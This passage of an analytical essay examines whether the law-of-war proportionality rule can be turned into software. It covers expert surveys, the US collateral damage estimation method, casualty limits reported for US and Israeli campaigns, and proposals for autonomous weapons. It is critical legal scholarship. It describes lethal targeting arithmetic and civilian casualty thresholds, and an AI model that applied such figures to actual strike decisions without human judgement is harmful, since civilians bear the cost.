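National authorities have offered slightly more guidance. Israel's High Court gave the example of a sniper firing from his porch. Shooting him would be proportionate even if it harmed a civilian, but bombing the building would not be if scores of residents and passers-by were harmed. In 2010 the German federal prosecutor decided that an air strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan would not have been disproportionate even if the attacker had expected dozens of civilian deaths, given the value of destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban.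 There are few such cases, and in none of them did the authorities put a number on the military advantage.

### The launcher in symbols

It is easy to write a formula that looks like the rule. Let A be a score for military advantage and H the expected number of civilian deaths. An attack is allowed when

k × A ≥ H

where k is the number of deaths that one point of advantage can justify. Suppose the staff score the launcher at 10 and expect four deaths. If k is 0.5, the left side is 5 and the strike is allowed. If k is 0.3, the left side is 3 and the strike is forbidden. A different score for the launcher can reverse either result:

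| Score for the launcher (A) | Deaths per point (k) | Most deaths allowed (k × A) | Strike expected to kill four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Allowed |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Forbidden |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Forbidden |
| 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 | Allowed |

The arithmetic is simple. The legal question is how to choose k and the scale for A, and the two choices depend on each other. If the staff switched from a 20-point scale to a 100-point scale, the launcher's score would rise from 10 to 50, and k would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 to give the same answers. An ally's k would therefore be meaningless to an army that did not also have the ally's scoring guide.

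The formula is also linear, so twice the advantage always justifies twice the deaths, and nothing in the treaty supports that. It leaves out injuries, and to include them someone would have to choose how much an injury counts relative to a death. If the strike would also injure ten residents, and the staff count each injury as a fifth of a death, H rises from 4 to 6 and the strike fails even at k = 0.5.

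The staff must also choose how to account for uncertainty. If the bomb has only a 70% chance of destroying the launcher, they could multiply the score by 0.7, which gives 7, and the strike again fails at k = 0.5. They could also multiply harm by its probability, but then a 1% chance of killing 400 people would count the same as the certain death of four, though a commander might reasonably fear the first more.

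### What 523 experts and officers agreed on

If k had an accepted value, specialists should know it. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. It surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel and, for comparison, 960 members of the American public. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much incidental civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

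The researchers assessed reliability by whether experts converged on similar answers, whether the answers responded to factors that ought to matter, and how well people resisted biases. The experts and officers, unlike the public, did well on the second measure. They also showed an appropriate understanding of the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement among its own members about actual cases.

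The specialists seem to agree roughly on the shape of the formula, but not on a value for k × A. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the research, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan similarly describes a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of casualties. He says the team had hoped the experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

The article reports that the level of agreement in decisions differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Daniel Statman describes the Israelis as far less tolerant than their "international counterparts". This goes beyond the evidence, because all the other officers in the sample were American. The questionnaire answers also don't establish what either army does in war.

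The maximum number of deaths an officer would accept gives only the product k × A. An officer who would accept six deaths may value the target highly and be strict about civilian harm, or may think the target minor and be lax. Two such officers would give the same answer here but different answers for the next target. The respondents also lacked the staff, lawyers and intelligence reports that a commander planning a real attack would normally have.

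Some of the experts in Quebec had put the same hypothetical case to different militaries and received radically different answers. Others stressed that officers gradually develop common standards when they repeatedly train on scenarios and compare their views. Both could be true if each army trains its officers to its own standard. A shared standard would make officers more predictable, but an army could also train all its officers to accept too many civilian deaths.

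Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that efforts to apply proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. This is sensible advice for people, who can use their judgement after following a careful process, but a program that follows the same process still needs a number to reach a decision.

### Disputed inputs

The committee that proposed the reasonable commander standard also listed questions that the standard left open. They include what to count on each side, over what time and area to measure it, and how far commanders must endanger their own troops to spare civilians. Geiss quotes the list in *The Principle of Proportionality*, an article on the last question.

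Whether the safety of the attacker's own soldiers counts as military advantage is controversial. Australia counts it in its declaration on the treaty, and the American scholar Michael Schmitt agrees that the survival of personnel and equipment is a proper consideration. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, go further in their writing on terrorism. They see no reason to endanger soldiers in place of bystanders when the soldiers did not mix the fighters with civilians. Yves Sandoz, a Swiss lawyer, writes about the general idea of fighting without losses that if absolute security for soldiers means heavy civilian casualties, "this price is too high". Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, find that international law does not clearly settle how far a state may go to protect its soldiers.

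In Geiss's example, destroying an enemy tank brings a larger advantage while it is attacking troops than while it is driving through a village, because the strike also saves those troops. By the same reasoning, destroying the launcher brings a larger advantage while it is shelling the brigade. The assessment is harder when the commander could send a ground raid instead. Suppose a raid would probably kill one civilian and three soldiers, while the air strike would kill four civilians and no soldiers. If the commander adds two points to the air strike for each soldier it spares, A rises from 10 to 16, and the strike now passes even at k = 0.3. Geiss notes that this involves a different kind of speculation, because the commander is comparing a planned attack with one that will never happen.

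The legal experts were much closer to agreement on children. Several in Quebec said "a life is a life", and nobody argued that the law gives a child's death extra weight. One thought medical staff might count for more because they save others, but most were sceptical. They worried that if some lives could weigh more, armies would soon decide that others weighed less. They also acknowledged that most soldiers instinctively apply a stricter standard when children are at risk. A programmer following the law would therefore give everyone the same weight, and a commander who wanted stricter protection for children could add it through the ROE.

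Long-term effects can outweigh the immediate ones. Bombing the power station might kill nobody immediately but cause six deaths in the hospitals over the following month. If engineers restored the supply within two days, there might be only one death. If the limit were five deaths, the attack's legality would depend on a forecast of how quickly the power would be restored.

Some of Gisel's experts thought that an attacker who intended to repair the damage could take the planned repairs into account. Others replied that the attacker might fail to capture the area, or might change its mind after the attack had been judged lawful. They trusted repairs by the enemy even less, and feared that counting on them would discourage the enemy from repairing anything. Most of the group strongly rejected the idea that expected humanitarian aid could make an otherwise excessive attack lawful. These are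 good reasons for a cautious programmer to leave repairs out of the calculation, though leaving them out is also a legal choice.

Judging each attack separately can miss the total harm, which matters more for software than for a single commander. A program that allowed four deaths per launcher could approve 100 such strikes, which together would kill 400 people. In the Kupreškić case, ICTY judges suggested that many attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might be unlawful in combination. The committee on NATO's bombing disagreed, at least about criminal liability, and wrote that an accumulation of lawful attacks does not in itself amount to a crime.

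### Where formal models get their numbers

Armies have used simple models to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for years. Gisel describes a matrix in which staff rate both military advantage and incidental harm as low, medium or high. Low advantage with high harm automatically counts as excessive, and certain other combinations go to a more senior commander. Some armies use numbers instead of words. Many of the experts found these tools very useful as long as they supported a commander's decision and did not replace it. Staff supply the ratings, but whoever filled in the matrix has already chosen a rough k for each box. The ethical governor's table of acceptable damage works in much the same way, using values its designers invented.

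*Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018) proposes starting from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who tried to measure pleasure and pain. Winter argues that proportionality is essentially a utilitarian idea because it requires the gain from an attack to outweigh the harm. This differs slightly from the treaty, under which harm can slightly exceed the gain without being excessive. If harm and gain had a common unit, Winter's version would fix k at exactly 1. He leaves the design of the algorithms to policy makers, military officials and programmers, who would have to supply both the unit and the scores.

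The most detailed proposal is a 2022 framework by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They wanted to counter the view that machines could never apply distinction and proportionality, and designed a hypothetical system around the steps that commanders follow when they select targets. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system lists the possible decisions, such as attacking a given target with a given weapon at a given time.
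2. It predicts the possible results of each decision and their probabilities.
3. It scores every result for military advantage, civilian lives and other values, and uses the probabilities to calculate an expected score for each decision.
4. It discards any decision that breaks a weapons treaty, misses the commander's goals or fails one of three tests on civilian harm.
5. It ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage.

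The proportionality test divides the score for incidental harm by the score for military advantage and allows the attack if the ratio is no greater than a threshold, p. This rearranges the formula from the launcher example, with p in place of k. Human annotators would score each possible outcome on every value, and a machine-learning model would learn to predict the scores for new outcomes. Kwik and colleagues do not say where p comes from.

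They separate the scoring, which a neural network could do, from the legal tests, which the system would apply openly so that people could check them. They defend the opaque scoring on the ground that the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders assess advantage and harm. But this makes the wrong part transparent. Anyone can check whether 0.4 is less than 0.5, but a lawyer investigating the strike would want to know why the launcher scored 10, and the reason would be hidden inside the network.

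If the annotators disagreed as much as the specialists in the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the model would probably learn a compromise that few of them held. An army that replaced its American annotators with Israeli ones might also get a stricter weapon, even if the code stayed the same.

Two of the other tests differ from the legal rules they are meant to implement. The treaty requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, but the framework selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a small missile would kill three people at the launcher and score 6 for military advantage, because it might only damage the vehicle, while a bomb would kill four and score 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the system picks the bomb. That may be lawful, since commanders need not give up too much advantage to reduce harm, but the ratio determines how much advantage they should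 give up. The test for choosing between two targets has a clearer error because, as written, it selects the second target whenever the two offer different advantages, a case that Article 57(3) does not cover.

Kwik and colleagues present the framework as exploratory and make no claim about how well anyone could build it. It shows which quantities a machine would need and where in the process, but not that anyone can obtain the two most important ones.

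### Easier tests

Finding the least harmful way to destroy a target is a far more promising task for a computer. If three equally effective weapons would each destroy the launcher, and the staff expect them to kill four, six and nine people, the first is the least harmful. Making that comparison requires neither k nor a score for military advantage.

Reducing civilian harm as far as feasible does not make an attack proportionate. Gisel's experts noted that American forces usually assess proportionality at the end of the process, after taking precautions to reduce the harm, while some European forces assess it early and then repeat the assessment. Some of the experts saw a danger in the American order, because a commander who has done everything feasible to reduce the harm may assume that whatever remains is proportionate. A program that only searched for the least force or the least harm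 would have the same flaw, because it would never compare the remaining harm with the military advantage. If the best available weapon would kill 90 civilians to destroy a single truck, the program would still select it.

Lin and colleagues were optimistic about programming the law of war into robots. Much of their optimism rested on the argument that a robot should only have to break the law less often than human soldiers do, which they thought a low standard because soldiers break it so often. Investigators could test this for crimes such as shooting prisoners by counting violations by robots and by soldiers, but for proportionality they would first have to agree on which attacks were violations. The robot that strikes the launcher, for example, acts lawfully if k is 0.5 but unlawfully if k is 0.3.

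### Whether there is a right answer

The disagreement among specialists could mean that k has no right value, or only that people are bad at finding it. People certainly make some mistakes that the law can identify. *What I don't know can hurt you*, a series of psychological experiments, found that people often assume unidentified bystanders in a war zone are combatants and acceptable losses, whereas the treaty requires presuming that they are civilians. Anyone who makes this error leaves civilians out of H, and a machine that applied the treaty's presumption consistently would do better.

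Such mistakes probably do not explain the whole spread. The specialists tested by Statman and colleagues understood the principle and responded to the relevant factors. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment on targeted killings, also found that the judgements of 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to the facts that ought to matter. Both groups did much of what the rule requires, yet specialists still reach different answers.

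Moral and political values explain at least some of the difference among ordinary people. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes six studies by Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler, with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. In most of the studies, participants read about a country fighting in self-defence that was preparing to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area, then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Right-leaning participants consistently gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, whether the enemy was real or invented, and whether they imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers.

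The best explanation was how much weight people gave to protecting individuals from harm and treating them fairly. In the last study, the researchers changed what participants believed about the views of their own political group, but participants' personal answers did not change. The researchers also asked how many deaths were unavoidable, to separate moral judgements from beliefs about what the strike required. The participants were members of the public answering moral questions, so the results do not directly measure how officers apply the law. Still, they suggest that k partly reflects moral values and that better intelligence would not make everyone choose the same k.

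Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Doctors disagree about diagnoses, and a later test often shows who was right. After the strike on the launcher, investigators could count the dead and find out whether the brigade crossed the river safely, which would help the staff improve their estimates of H and perhaps their scores for A. But no observation after the strike would show whether four deaths were too many for that advantage, so neither a commander nor a machine could learn k from results.

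One of the experts in Quebec described an attack that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and would also damage a school. That expert saw no clear answer to whether the attack would be proportionate. Another wondered whether this showed that the law was imprecise, but most thought the law could work while leaving commanders a margin of appreciation, a term from European human rights law for a range of acceptable decisions. They thought that reasonable commanders differ within limits and share an understanding of where those limits are.

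This fits the evidence better than a single hidden value or no standard at all. In the launcher case, suppose every reasonable commander would choose a k between 0.2 and 0.8. With A at 10, they would all allow a strike expected to kill two people and all forbid one expected to kill nine. If four deaths were expected, the law would leave the choice to the commander. These figures are invented, and nobody has established what the real limits are.

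There is a serious argument for a stricter reading. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty states that in cases that leave room for hesitation, "the interests of the civilian population should prevail". A programmer who followed this would use the lowest value in the range, 0.2, and the launcher would survive. But the commentary is not binding, and it is hard to reconcile with a wide margin of appreciation, because a commander who had to choose the strictest reasonable answer would have no margin.

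*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a more sceptical philosophical article about the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. A reviewer would then ask whether the commander showed the care for civilians that a good commander would. That may be a better question to put to a person, but it doesn't give a programmer a value for k.

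If the law does allow a range, different commanders can lawfully choose different values within it. A program needs either one value or an instruction to refer the case to someone who will choose. An overly permissive value in a program would affect every strike, not just one officer's decision about one launcher. Technologically advanced forces usually document their targeting decisions, so they could look to those records for guidance. The experts in Quebec disagreed about whether states should publish such records even after a war, because future enemies could exploit them. The records would show how many deaths past commanders had accepted for each kind of target, but someone would still have to decide whether those commanders had been right.

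## Damage estimates and casualty limits fixed in advance

Armies have formulas for how many deaths to expect from an attack, though nobody has an agreed formula for whether four deaths are excessive. Some armies also set in advance how many civilians a commander may put at risk without asking a superior. A computer can easily compare the two numbers, so this part of military practice already looks much like an algorithm.

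### The American estimation method

The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all US commands. The military has since replaced it with a classified edition, so some details may have changed.

An analyst first looks for civilians, civilian buildings and other protected sites within the radius around the target where the weapon could do unacceptable harm. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level. The higher levels use more specific radii, but they also restrict which weapon the attacker may use and how.

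| Level | Basis of the estimate | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One radius for almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory | Less than a 10% chance of seriously wounding a person standing in the open |
| 2 | A general radius for precision-guided weapons | The same |
| 3 | A radius for the particular weapon and fuze | The same |
| 4 | A radius for the particular warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target | Less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from blast |
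| 5 | An estimated number of civilian casualties | The casualty limit in the ROE |

Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building. The instruction gives two different thresholds for this level: less than 1% structural damage in one place, and a less than 1% probability of structural damage in another. The engineers who compiled the radii presumably know which one they used, but a programmer could not tell from the text.

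The radii come from weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models. Analysts can often reduce the danger without changing the target, for example by moving the aim point or delaying the fuze so that the bomb buries itself before exploding. According to Defense Daily, an American trade publication, software has automated much of this work.

Level 1 also requires that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid target under the ROE. If the target also serves civilians, the analyst must carry out a level 5 estimate. If the newest image of the area is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

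### Counting the residents

At level 5, the analyst applies this formula to each building or outdoor site within reach of the weapon:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The area includes every floor. The number of people comes from a regional table, which has separate figures for homes, schools, shops and other places by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor has two values. For a building, it is 1.0 if the inner half of the weapon's radius touches any part of it, and 0.25 if only the outer half does. The formula does not separate deaths from injuries.

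Suppose the apartment block beside the launcher measures 100 feet by 50 and has four floors, which makes 20,000 square feet. A quarter of it, or 5,000 square feet, lies within the radius, but only in the outer half. If the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, the estimates are:

- Night: 5 × 3 × 0.25 = 3.75, which the analyst rounds up to 4
- Day: 5 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, which the analyst rounds up to 2

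If the launcher stood slightly closer to the block, so that the inner half of the radius just touched a corner, the factor would jump to 1.0. The estimates would rise to 15 at night and 5 by day, although the danger to the residents would hardly change.

The analyst then compares the total with the casualty limit. If the limit is five, the daytime strike passes even with the launcher in the closer position, and the analyst marks the target "Day attack only". If the estimate exceeds the limit at every available time, the strike needs approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated that authority. Exceeding the American limit therefore changes who must approve a strike but does not in itself forbid it.

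A strike that stays within the casualty limit is not necessarily proportionate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list five basic questions for every attack, and the last has two parts, whether the harm would be excessive and whether the commander must refer the decision to a superior. The appendix on level 5 repeats only the second part, probably as an abbreviation, since it restates the proportionality rule a few lines later. But the second part is also the only one that can be answered with the worksheet.

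### What the estimate leaves out

The instruction says that analysts must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Several of its exclusions would matter at the apartment block:

- Passers-by. The method leaves out people walking down the street and cars driving past, unless intelligence can predict them.
- Secondary explosions. The rockets on the launcher could blow up and do more damage than the bomb, but the method does not try to predict this.
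- Malfunctions. The method assumes that the bomb and its guidance work as designed.
- Some other weapons. Commanders need no such estimate for tank guns or for aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, though the law of war still applies to them.

When time is short, an aircrew or forward observer may make a quicker "field" estimate, which the instruction calls a degraded mode that carries more risk.

According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The method can do little to prevent these incidents because staff use it mainly to count the people around a target. If they mistake a family's car for a bomber's, their estimate won't include the family inside.

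### An average of four

The formula gives a single figure for each period of the day, but two buildings with the same figure can carry very different risks. In another version of the launcher case, the staff have watched the part of the block within reach of the bomb. They think there is a 70% chance that it is empty, a 20% chance that five people are inside, and a 10% chance that thirty are, perhaps because relatives have come to shelter there. The strike would kill everyone present. The expected number of deaths is:

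(0.7 × 0) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.1 × 30) = 0 + 1 + 3 = 4

The strike passes a limit of five, yet one such strike in ten kills thirty people, and none ever kills exactly four. Whether it passes depends on which figure the staff compare with the limit:

| Figure compared with the limit | Deaths | Result with a limit of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most likely outcome | 0 | Passes |
| The average | 4 | Passes |
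| The number that the strike has a 95% chance of not exceeding | 30 | Fails |

The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it does not specify which of these figures to use. An order that sets a limit of five should therefore specify which figure the limit applies to. A limit on the average allows a strike that sometimes kills thirty people, while a limit on the third figure blocks one that usually kills nobody, so a commander would have to decide which mistake is worse.

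A program given only the average of four expected deaths also could not calculate how many deaths waiting might prevent. Three of the four come from the one case in ten where thirty people are inside. If another hour of watching would reveal such a crowd, and the staff would then call off the strike, the expected number would fall from four to one. The duty to take feasible precautions favours waiting, if the launcher will not fire in the meantime.

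The American method partly guards against underestimates, since it rounds up and uses standard maximum population densities. But the normal maximum for an apartment block may be far too low once people from other districts have fled there. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures, which built a bias into the models.

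### Estimates and confirmed deaths

Armies could check their estimates against the number of people who died, but neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published such a comparison. Garlasco said that US forces stopped ground investigations in 2015 and that the number of anticipated deaths is "never checked against actual deaths".

The Pentagon's spokesman, Mike Howard, replied that civilian casualties have so many causes that it is generally impractical to produce statistics on a single tool. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said he had seen differences between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the better argument, since an army can record how wrong an estimate was even if the many causes make it hard to work out why. Better calibration would not always mean fewer strikes because, according to another article in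 Defense Daily, an army that overestimates casualties is holding back unnecessarily.

Errors in individual cases can be large. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know about the crowd inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, and a density table would not have predicted the crowd.

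The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths to three air strikes in Yemen in 2025, but its entries on the strikes contain no estimates made before the attacks. The investigators interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites because the areas were contested. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while its text lists the reverse, which would lower the total to 132 deaths.

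### American casualty limits

The United States began to set casualty limits after it failed to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found him leaving his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians.

Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that they were bodyguards. He said US Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree in advance on limits for bystander deaths, mainly for use against lawyers and "other second guessers". A commander with a limit of six who saw four bystanders could strike. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, though it could be 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden.

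Defense Daily dates the relaxation of these rules to the end of 2016, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) already reported a greater tolerance for civilian casualties that April. It linked the change to a revised strategy under which US forces would put more pressure on Islamic State's capital, Raqqa, and help recapture the Iraqi city of Ramadi.

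Gersten later became a deputy commander in that campaign. When he expected a strike to exceed the limit, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He recalled that Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the limit led Gersten to ask for permission, which Austin never refused.

The Pentagon dropped the limits from its doctrine in 2018 because, Howard said, it had found them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco also thought they had served little purpose, since nobody could trust the estimates. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm, and thought the numbers made commanders consider people they would never meet. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond the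 law and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Unlike Deptula's objection, which is about where to set the limit, Garlasco's would apply to any limit.

### Limits in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's casualty limits comes from journalists. Fortune (2024) relayed a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that early in the war the military had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The magazine's sources also said that some automated systems often misjudged how many other people were present.

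The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that at 1 pm on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each air strike. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, quotes the investigation as saying that for some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, the military had authority to kill more than 100 civilians.

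The military also changed its limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. According to Common Dreams, an order of 8 October replaced an earlier limit with one of up to 500 civilians a day. Dawn, which carried a Reuters story about the investigation, reports that the military removed a daily limit.

The accuracy of the estimates is also in dispute. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* repeats the investigation's finding that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. The NZ Herald describes data-mining software that predicts how many civilians a raid might harm, and says these predictions help Israel comply with international law. They can help with compliance only if they are reasonably accurate. Ben-Zvi's *Legally Blind* (2025), a critique of the newspaper's coverage, quotes the newspaper's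 finding that Israel "routinely failed to conduct post-strike reviews of civilian harm".

The Israeli military denied the investigation's allegations, Ynet reports. According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said that its means and methods had consistently followed the law. It separately told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives, in accordance with the rules on proportionality and precautions, and that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that the military has also denied that Lavender, the system at the centre of the +972 report, is an AI system for identifying operatives.

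Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* says the newspaper used Airwars data to show the effect of the new policy. The data include 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These death tolls are consistent with the reported limits, but they do not show how many deaths the staff had expected or who the targets were.

### Different numbers under the same law

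The wording of the proportionality rule has not changed since 1977, but the limits have moved a great deal:

| Campaign | Reported casualty limit |
| --- | --- |
| US invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| US campaigns during much of Obama's presidency | 0 for most targets |
| US doctrine from 2018 | None |
| Israeli air strikes in Gaza from 7 October 2023 | 20 for strikes that mid-ranking officers could approve, and more than 100 for some senior leaders |

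Political and strategic decisions explain much of this. The United States tolerated more casualties when it wanted faster progress against Islamic State, and Israel raised its limit within hours of a surprise attack.

A higher limit can still be lawful. A government can set its limit well below what the law allows, as the United States presumably did when it chose zero, and later raise it without reaching the legal maximum. The American instruction presents its method partly as a way to apply policy restrictions that go beyond the law, and says that nobody should treat it as evidence of customary law. But a government can also raise the limit too far, and the number alone is not enough to tell whether it has, because what is lawful depends on the target. Twenty expected deaths might be lawful in a strike on a commander directing an offensive but plainly excessive in a strike on a junior fighter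 asleep at home. Israel's statement that its rules remained lawful is therefore a claim about thousands of separate strikes, and the limit of 20 is not enough to prove or disprove it.

A programmer should treat a casualty limit as an order. The software should record who issued the limit, which targets it covers and when it expires, and should stop using it after that.

### Setting values before the attack

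Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, gave practical reasons for settling such matters in advance. They expected combat to become too fast for human operators and thought enemies would jam the links to remotely controlled weapons. They also argued that even a fully autonomous weapon still depends on people, because a designer or operator must program its parameters and an operator must decide to use it in a particular place. A casualty limit could be one of these parameters.

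Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, worked this idea out in detail as a question of ethics. He divides a proportionality judgement into an estimate of the harm, an assessment of the military advantage and a decision about whether the harm is excessive. Different people can carry out these steps at different times, he argues, and software can take over the first because it is mostly physics. He accepts that no machine below human intelligence could do the third. He proposes three ways around this:

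- Avoid the question. Commanders use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where precautions remove the danger to them. He thinks this would cover almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting in places such as deserts.
- Decide for one target. A commander sets the largest acceptable harm for a specific target. The weapon makes its own estimate on arrival and strikes only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając cites earlier work by Thurnher for this method.
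- Put "price tags" on types of equipment. Every few days, commanders decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying, say, any tank in a given sector. The weapon then searches for tanks and applies that number.

The first method is the safest, but it does not help with a launcher beside an apartment block. The second would let a commander send a drone after the launcher with a casualty limit of five. Zając stresses that such a decision is valid only for a limited time. A rail link will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

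The price tags are the most controversial of the three. The legal scholar Markus Wagner wrote that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar at a particular moment. Zając replies that if this were true even an hour ahead, armies could not use torpedoes or artillery, which also take time to arrive. Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Zając thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. He also compares price tags to triage and vaccine distribution, where experts set the priorities in advance so that doctors do not have to improvise.

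Zając is persuasive about the extremes, but a weapon needs a single casualty limit between one and 100, and specialists have not agreed on how to choose it. His claim that estimating harm is mostly physics also goes too far, because physics can predict whether a wall will fall but not whether people are behind it.

### Limits as allowances

A casualty limit can become an allowance if commanders stop weighing harm once the estimate falls within it, as in Gersten's example of a commander with a limit of six and four bystanders. At the apartment block, a strike expected to kill four people would fall within a limit of five even if the launcher had run out of rockets and the enemy had no more. The law would still require the commander to ask what the strike would achieve and to look for a way to kill fewer people.

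A limit also gives staff a reason to prefer low estimates. The American instruction lets analysts base the radius on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and warns that the choice can change the result. Zając points out that a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate. Software has no such motive, but people still choose its inputs. Investigators could test for this by plotting the estimates in an army's strike records. If many were just below the limit and few just above it, the staff were probably adjusting their estimates to stay within it.

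A fixed limit causes a different problem when the military advantage changes. If headquarters sets the launcher's casualty limit at five for the night of the river crossing, a drone that arrives at noon the next day may still apply it. Zając answers that a pilot who is out of radio contact can also act on old orders. The comparison is fair, but it is mainly a reason to make limits expire sooner.

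He also argues that fixed casualty limits would make weapons more cautious than people, because a weapon would ignore any extra advantage in the particular situation. This holds only if commanders base the limit for each type of target on its lowest likely value. Suppose half the tanks in a sector would justify one civilian death each and the other half seven. A limit based on the average would be four, and the weapon would accept up to four deaths for tanks that justify only one. A limit of one would prevent this, but the army would then have to pass up many lawful strikes on the more important tanks. Zając acknowledges that an abandoned tank may be worth almost nothing and that a weapon may fail to recognise it as abandoned.

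### Many small approvals

A casualty limit on each strike does not limit total casualties. If 100 strikes each carry the risks in the occupancy example, a limit of five would allow every one, but about ten would kill thirty people each. After ten strikes, the chance that at least one has killed thirty is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The law is unsettled on whether strikes should be assessed together or separately. Some states measure military advantage over an attack as a whole. If a program credits each strike for its part in a larger operation, there is a good argument that, for consistency, it should also count the civilian harm of the whole operation.

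A daily limit like the one reported in Gaza would do some of this, and a computer could easily keep the running total. At 20 civilians per strike, a limit of 500 would allow 25 strikes a day. But the order of the strikes would then matter, because an army could use up the limit on minor targets in the morning and have nothing left for an important one in the evening, unless someone reserved a share or could approve more.

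Consistent errors in the estimates would also add up in the running total, although random ones tend to cancel out over many strikes. If the true average for each launcher strike were six deaths instead of four, 100 strikes would kill about 600 people while the software recorded 400. Because the results of individual strikes vary between zero and thirty deaths, investigators would need reliable death counts from roughly 100 strikes to tell an average of four from an average of six with reasonable confidence.

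## Using trained models in place of written rules

The methods described so far require somebody to replace vague words with tests a machine can carry out. A programmer had to break "hostile intent" into five proxies, and the staff had to turn "excessive" into a score and a threshold. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to make this step unnecessary. Staff can give a model the order as written, describe the scene, and ask whether the order permits firing. The model will produce an answer even though nobody has defined "hostile intent" for it.

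### Applying a standard without defining its terms

Vestner (2024) took the older view in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that somebody must first convert the law's qualitative judgements into quantitative ones. Somebody had to do this for the ethical governor, and still has to for a drone's target profile.

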